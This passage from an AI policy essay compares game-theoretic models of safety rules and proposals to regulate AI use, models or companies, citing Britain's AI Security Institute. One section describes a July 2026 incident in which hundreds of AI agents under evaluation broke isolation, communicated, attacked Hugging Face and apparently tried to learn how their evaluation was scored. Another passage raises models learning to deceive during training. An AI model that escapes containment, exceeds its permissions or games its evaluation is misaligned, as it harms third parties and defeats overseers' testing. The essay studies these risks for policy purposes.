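Bargaining over revenue doesn't remove the problem. Laufer and colleagues simulated 49,686 games with different floors and revenue shares. With each of the three methods they tried for choosing the split, some floors backfired. In the worked example, the split that maximised joint earnings under the 0.9 floor would give the developer about 89 percent of revenue and half the safety work, but final safety would still be 0.9.

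The split affects which floors backfire. If the developer's share in the example is fixed at 20 percent, only floors between 0.9 and 1.0 backfire. At 80 percent, the range starts at about 0.61. The risk of backfiring is therefore greater where developers take most of the money.

### A different contract, a different answer

In the game analyzed in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026), a minimum standard for either side never lowers the final level of safety. One developer serves several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot to answer customers. The developer invests in safety and negotiates a fee with each firm. The firms then do their own safety work and compete for customers.

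Tsoy attributes the disagreement to Laufer and colleagues' simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining. The timing of the bargain seems to matter most. In the earlier game, a developer keeps its share of revenue even if it leaves all the safety work to the specialist. In Tsoy's, a developer that does less leaves its customers with higher costs, so they agree to pay it less.

Changing only the contract reverses the result in the worked example. Suppose the specialist keeps the revenue, subtracts its own safety costs, and pays half of the remainder as a fee negotiated after the developer has invested. With no rules, the developer still invests 0.5, and final safety is 1.5. A floor on the specialist changes nothing if it is below 1.5, but a floor of 1.6 makes the developer invest slightly more, about 0.53.

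Real contracts vary. Qian, Mehra and Liu (2026), in *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*, describe developers that charge mainly by the volume of data a customer processes. A small software firm usually has to accept the advertised price, and the developer won't lower it just because a new rule has raised the firm's costs. Backfiring is therefore more plausible for small firms that depend heavily on one developer.

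Rules for developers also look less powerful in Tsoy's game. If a modest rule makes the developer do more safety work, its customers may cut their own by an equivalent amount, leaving the final product no safer. The rule can still save money, because one improvement by the developer replaces the same work by many customers. Shifting existing liability from customers to the developer doesn't change safety either, since the developer recovers the cost through higher fees. That result holds only if the developer and its customers negotiate over both fees and safety work, which a small customer may not be able to do.

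Both games are theoretical, and neither paper tests its predictions on real companies.

### What buyers can see

Laufer and colleagues assume that a safer product earns more. Shavell's work on restaurants explains why it might not. If diners can't tell which restaurants are clean, a restaurant that spends more on hygiene can't charge more for its meals. Without liability, it has little reason to spend the money.

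Buyers of AI have similar trouble. Qian and colleagues give the example of DoNotPay, which sold a "robot lawyer" that fell short of its advertising. Epic's sepsis tool is another example. Where buyers can't recognise safety at all, the unregulated level of safety may be close to zero, and even a weak rule for the specialist is likely to help. The backfiring result matters more in markets that already reward safety. In Qian and colleagues' game, policies that strengthen competition over quality always benefit consumers but reduce the profits of the firms that adapt the models.

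The companies' earnings also leave out harm to people who don't buy the product. Tsoy adds harm to consumers in an extension and finds that it doesn't always justify more safety work. Safer AI costs firms less to use, so they use more of it, and any harm that training can't prevent becomes more common. Shavell describes the same problem with drivers who are careful but drive too much.

### Safety as a single number

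In Laufer and colleagues' game, the specialist can make up for any safety work the developer leaves undone. In practice, the software firm may not be able to fix a fault in the model's parameters, and the developer can't test a drug database it has never seen. If the two kinds of work aren't interchangeable, a developer's reliance on the specialist could result in a worse product than the game predicts.

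The game also assumes that specialists never make a model less safe, though Laufer and colleagues acknowledge that retraining for performance can do so. *Game-Theoretic Data Allocation for Expert Specialization and Routing* (2026) reports that every retrained model in its tests was far less safe than the original, but this reflects the particular training data more than retraining in general. When retraining makes a model less safe, a floor for the developer wouldn't guarantee a safe product.

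### More customers, more developers

Most developers sell to several industries, so a rule can have effects beyond the industry it covers. Suppose the developer in the original example also supplies a maker of legal software whose costs and revenue are the same as the first customer's. The developer's work now brings in twice as much, so the developer invests 1.0 and both products reach 1.5.

Now a regulator sets a safety floor of 1.4 for medical products only. The developer can rely on the medical firm to meet it, so extra safety work raises the developer's revenue only from the legal product. The developer cuts its investment to 0.5 and earns 2.15 instead of 2.00. The medical product's safety falls to 1.4. The legal product's safety, which the rule doesn't cover, falls to 1.0, and a health regulator would have no reason to look for that drop.

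Competition between developers could prevent this. In the example with one specialist, the firm earning 0.09 could earn 0.75 by switching to a developer that still invested 0.5. But switching is expensive once a firm has built and tested a product around one model. Tsoy suggests that adding developers would lower their fees without changing the amount of safety work, but this is in a game where rules don't backfire even before developers are added.

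### If the specialist ignores the rule

Laufer and colleagues assume strict penalties for breaking the rules, and Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement. In the worked example, the specialist earns 0.09 if it meets the 0.9 floor, but 0.25 if it ignores the floor and adds its usual 0.5. It therefore gains by cheating unless the expected penalty is more than 0.16.

If the developer has already stopped its own safety work because it trusted the rule, final safety is only 0.5, half the level with no regulation. A developer that expected the specialist to cheat would have kept investing, and safety would have stayed at 1.0. An unenforced rule therefore does the most damage when the developer expects the regulator to enforce it.

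## Three proposals: regulate the use, the model or the company

People who advise governments on AI disagree about what to regulate. Some would regulate only what people do with AI, some would regulate the most capable models, and others would regulate the companies that build those models.

### Regulating use

Andreessen Horowitz, a technology venture capital firm, wants governments to regulate the use of AI. In *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, written for the firm, Perault (2025) points out that no single law governs how companies build computers. The law punishes someone who attacks a person with a hammer, but has no special rules for making hammers. Legislators likewise left the protocols that carry web pages and email unregulated, and held people responsible for what they did online.

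Perault also argues that large companies can afford the lawyers that complicated rules on training models would require, while start-ups can't. Rules meant to protect consumers could therefore leave them with fewer companies to choose from. Perault would rather enforce existing laws against fraud, discrimination and deception, partly by teaching prosecutors to handle AI cases. The firm could profit from this policy, but its worry about start-ups is reasonable.

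Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher who co-wrote an influential paper on training language models, compares a general-purpose model to a pen or a computer in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), because nobody can guarantee that people will use any of these harmlessly. He argues that a law demanding such a guarantee would push developers to keep their models private and offer the public only a restricted service. A few companies and governments would then control the full version of what might be a very powerful technology, and everyone else would have a strong reason to steal it.

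Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, explain why a model often lacks the information to distinguish good uses from bad ones. A phishing email may only mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to open an attachment. The danger is in the attachment, which the model never receives. A model that refused to write such emails would also have to refuse many ordinary ones. Email scanners and lists of dangerous websites can catch attacks that the model can't, so Narayanan and Kapoor would put most defences outside the model.

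Their claim is narrower than their title suggests. It is mainly about misuse and applies less strongly to accidents. They also allow exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which a model should refuse to produce in any context.

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) raises the serious objection that a model might learn during training to deceive people. Its users generally couldn't detect this and might be the ones harmed, so a rule for users would make little sense. *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (Cullen O'Keefe, 2024) takes the middle position that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the product or the place where people use it.

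Howard has a partial answer. *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024) distinguishes releasing a model, which means giving its weights and code to others, from deploying it, which means running it as part of a system. Howard would regulate only deployment, including deployment inside the developer's own company. A developer that ran a deceptive model would then have the same duties as any other user. The difficulty is finding a regulator to enforce those duties, because AI laboratories, unlike hospitals and banks, don't belong to a sector that already has inspectors.

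### Britain has the experts but not the powers

In practice, Britain comes close to regulating only the use of AI. It has no general AI statute, so the medicines and devices regulator, the financial regulators and others apply existing law in their own fields. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation within the government, tests frontier models.

This gives the government information that sector regulators would struggle to produce. In *Artificial intelligence update* (2026), Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, told Parliament that AISI had found the length of hacking tasks frontier models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. The newest models were improving even faster. A hospital regulator would have had little reason to measure this, although it matters to every hospital with a computer network.

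But AISI has no legal right to test a model if the developer refuses. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a November report by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists this among ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. Others include the lack of mandatory incident reports, of controls on how developers use models internally, and of a power to stop dangerous work.

In an October 2026 speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan recalled that Britain appointed its first four factory inspectors in 1833. Parliament had already passed laws to protect children in the mills, but the state couldn't enforce them. AISI has nearly the opposite problem, with more than a hundred technical experts but no law to enforce.

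The government may change this. Narayan (2026) told the committee's chairman in September that ministers were keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". In the October speech he promised to legislate "wherever necessary". *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the government was planning some changes to legislation. Parliament's human rights committee wants a new body to regulate the entire AI supply chain, according to *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (Woollacott, 2026).

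On November 30 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, read MPs part of a letter in which the directors of the AI Security Institute (AISI) warned that AI companies were using AI to build their next models (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). He called for "a new conversation about AI" (Byrne, 2026). In early December, AISI still depended on developers' cooperation.

### Regulating the model

The case for regulating models starts with the fact that some dangers come from a model's abilities, whatever product contains it. A model that is good at breaking into computers could help an attacker whether a company sells it for writing code or for answering customers' emails. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, call this concern "upstream" safety. Traditional safety engineering is "downstream", because engineers assess a system in the setting where people will use it, such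 as a self-driving car on a particular kind of road.

The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, argues that separate regulators for airlines, medicine and other sectors would miss systems that evade human control and misuse that crosses sectors. It wants a central regulator that asks more of developers as their models become more capable. A central regulator could also test each model once, so that sector regulators wouldn't each need their own testing team.

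Rules on use can also cover far more businesses than rules on a few models. Dean Ball, an American policy writer, and Ketan Ramakrishnan make this point in their 2025 paper. Their example is HB 1709, a bill that Texas legislators considered until March of that year. It would have required many businesses to write a risk plan and an impact assessment for AI that materially affected people's access to jobs, loans and other services. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a business could have needed both documents to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. A rule for frontier models would have required paperwork from only a handful of developers.

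This is a good objection to HB 1709 but a weaker one to Perault's proposal, which relies mostly on existing law. In Hyperdimensional's *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation* (2024), Ball himself had separated rules on uses of AI from rules on conduct, which apply whatever tool a person uses. For example, the EU's AI Act restricts software that infers people's emotions at work, although a manager may lawfully do the same by looking at an employee's face. Ball prefers conduct rules, and Perault's proposal is closer to these than its title suggests.

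The hardest problem for model regulation is deciding which models to cover. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations in training. That month OpenAI introduced o1-mini, a small model that outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and coding but almost certainly fell below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan explain that a model can also improve by computing more when it answers a question, which a training threshold doesn't count. The threshold also wouldn't cover hundreds of small models working together. Tech Policy Press' *Why Context Not Compute Is the Key to AI Governance* adds that a small model in a sensitive setting can do as much harm as a large one.

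Supporters can reply that regulators should measure dangerous abilities directly. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that this is practical yet, because researchers still disagree about how to measure a tendency to deceive. They also warn that a developer would have a reason not to look for dangerous abilities if its duties began only when it found one. A regulator with its own testers could look itself, but it would need the legal right of access that AISI lacks.

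### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would mainly regulate the company. They suggest, as an example, covering any developer that spent more than $1 billion on research and development of broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Legislators could choose another amount or count only spending on computation. Officials can track a company's spending more easily than the technical details of each model.

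They compare AI developers with banks. Regulators supervise the bank itself because a failure in its procedures can make a safe financial product risky overnight. A drug, by contrast, doesn't usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory, so regulators can approve it as a product. Like a bank, an AI developer can cause harm through carelessness, and that harm may have little to do with the properties of any one model. For example, the developer might let a foreign government steal a valuable training method, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its security.

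A company regulator could also avoid deciding how much retraining turns a model into a new one, a question Sun and colleagues left open. It could require the developer to report regularly on major new abilities it finds in any of its models. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't say how strict the duties should be, but they describe a range from simple disclosure to the constant inspection that nuclear power stations face.

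In *AI Is Not A Product*, Leicht also favours rules for companies and for AI inputs such as computing power. Leicht argues that product rules address one harm at a time and make it hard to weigh harms against benefits elsewhere. For example, the same abilities that make a model a good tutor may help a criminal learn. Leicht admits that a lighter approach to individual products would mean accepting some preventable scams and job losses, though that is a lot to ask of the people who would suffer them.

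A developer might try to avoid a spending threshold by splitting into smaller companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one. They add that any attempt would be obvious because so few developers spend this much.

They have more trouble with the objection that dangerous abilities could spread to smaller developers. They say the largest developers would still need special supervision, but admit that they have no "very good answer" for the rest. They also leave narrow systems, such as those that process insurance claims, to other laws. The woman rejected by a biased recruitment tool would therefore still need a regulator that oversees how such tools are used.

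Some proposals combine the approaches. The original FRONTIER Act, for example, set thresholds for both computation and spending. Representative Trahan has since revised the bill, and the new version doesn't override stronger state laws, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating for their cybersecurity skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. METR, which investigated, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. About 700 joined the attack, and they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the evaluation. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

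The harm happened during a test, so no hospital, bank or other customer was involved. The table shows who would have had authority over the test under each proposal.

| Proposal | Authority before the break-in | Authority afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Regulate use through existing law | No regulator responsible for AI laboratories | Prosecutors and courts |
| Regulate use, including a developer's internal use | A new regulator of AI systems | The same regulator, prosecutors and courts |
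| Regulate models from the time of release | None | The model regulator, if OpenAI later wanted to release the model |
| Regulate models from the start of training | The model regulator | The model regulator |
| Regulate large developers | The company regulator | The company regulator |

California's lawsuit is the kind of remedy Perault prefers. If it succeeds, other developers will have good reason to contain their agents more carefully. But California filed it four months after the attack, and a worse attack might do damage that no court could repair.

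In 2023 Howard wrote that developing a model can't be harmful, because a model does nothing until someone uses it. Given the break-in, this is true only if testing a model counts as using it. Howard's 2024 definition of deployment does cover a model that a developer connects to outside systems during training. But a regulator of such use would need to understand how to contain AI agents and would spend its time inspecting a few developers, so it would be hard to distinguish from a regulator of models.

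Model regulation has its own weakness here, because many proposals require developers to test models before release, and these agents were taking such a test. More testing without better containment would create more opportunities for a break-in. In September, ARI (2026) and other groups urged the Senate to require independent evaluation before developers deploy models, even internally. That could catch some dangers earlier, but the evaluators would need strict containment rules too.

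The company proposal gives the clearest answer, because OpenAI spends far more than $1 billion a year on AI. A regulator wouldn't have to establish which model the agents used or whether 700 of them counted as one system. But it could have prevented the attack only if its rules covered containment and it enforced them. A duty only to disclose dangerous abilities might have changed nothing. A spending threshold would also miss small testing firms and public bodies such as AISI, which Narayan's statement to Parliament lists among the organisations that reported incidents with agents that summer.

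### Models that anyone can download

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy, run and retrain them. The developer can't see what people ask the model, and can't repair every copy the way Tesla could repair its cars by sending them new software.

In 2024 Howard described a retrained version of Qwen 2, a Chinese model that repeated the Chinese government's positions on Taiwan and Xinjiang. The retraining took about 0.03 percent as long as the original training, and the new version gave very different answers. Many people would welcome that change, but not the removal of safeguards that Sun and colleagues warned about. The sponsor of SB 1047 announced a change to the bill under which the original developer would have remained liable unless someone retrained the model with more than 25 percent of the original computation. That threshold is roughly 800 times what the Qwen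 retraining seems to have needed.

Howard concludes that a duty to prove a model safe before release would prevent developers from releasing the weights. Safety researchers would lose the chance to examine the best models directly, and smaller firms would have to rent them from large companies.

Narayanan and Kapoor would first ask how much an open model adds to the harm people can already do. In 2024, they and other researchers judged the added risk to be low for finding software flaws but substantial for making intimate images of people without their consent. The first judgement may no longer hold, because AISI has found that AI hacking abilities are improving quickly.

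A use regulator could still inspect a hospital that ran an open model. Narayanan and Kapoor would also make monitoring and reporting misuse a duty of anyone who hosts a model for others. Neither measure would stop a criminal with a private copy. A model regulator could prevent the original release but could not reverse it. This is why the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee treats "irreversible release" as a separate gap that needs stronger safeguards. A company regulator could impose the same safeguards on a large developer, but not on a small team that later removed the model's protections.

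National regulators also have little control over models that developers publish abroad. Ball and Ramakrishnan think governments might consider strict limits on who may possess or use powerful models if dangerous abilities became widely available. They warn that such limits would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close international cooperation. They are more confident about strengthening power grids and other critical infrastructure against attack, which would help no matter who had released the model.

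### Giving deployers enough to answer for the result

In *To Regulate General Purpose AI, Make the Model Move*, Engler (2022) would require developers that sell models for high-risk uses, such as hiring or medicine, to hand over the models themselves, along with documentation about the data and training. The firm that built the final product could then examine the model thoroughly and take full responsibility for the result.

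This would have helped the bank that rented a model for its loan decisions. With its own copy, the bank would know that the model was still the one it had tested. It could also run as many tests as it liked. Engler notes that paying by the amount of data discourages extensive testing.

But every customer with a copy would have to protect it from theft, and a small credit union might not have the staff to learn much from it. Making the customer fully responsible could also lead the developer to do less safety work, as in Laufer and colleagues' backfiring result. Engler concedes that transferring models would probably make deliberate misuse slightly worse.

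For frontier models, it would probably be better for independent testers to examine the weights on the developer's own computers and share their findings with customers. The bank would have less freedom to run its own tests, but fewer copies of the weights could be stolen.

Wang (2026), in *Final Authority in AI Governance*, proposes that the developer keep strong authority over whether to make a dangerous ability available, while the organisation using the model decides whether it can take a particular action. A developer may know its model best, but it doesn't know each customer's contracts, local laws or approval procedures. If the hospital's chatbot began sending orders to the pharmacy, the hospital would decide which ones needed a pharmacist's approval. Wang is also promoting his own system for recording such decisions, but the division makes sense without it.

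Wang gives the final decision to the organisation that authorises an action and bears its consequences. That works less well when the consequences fall on someone else. OpenAI authorised the test in July, but Hugging Face suffered the break-in and had no say in how OpenAI contained the agents.
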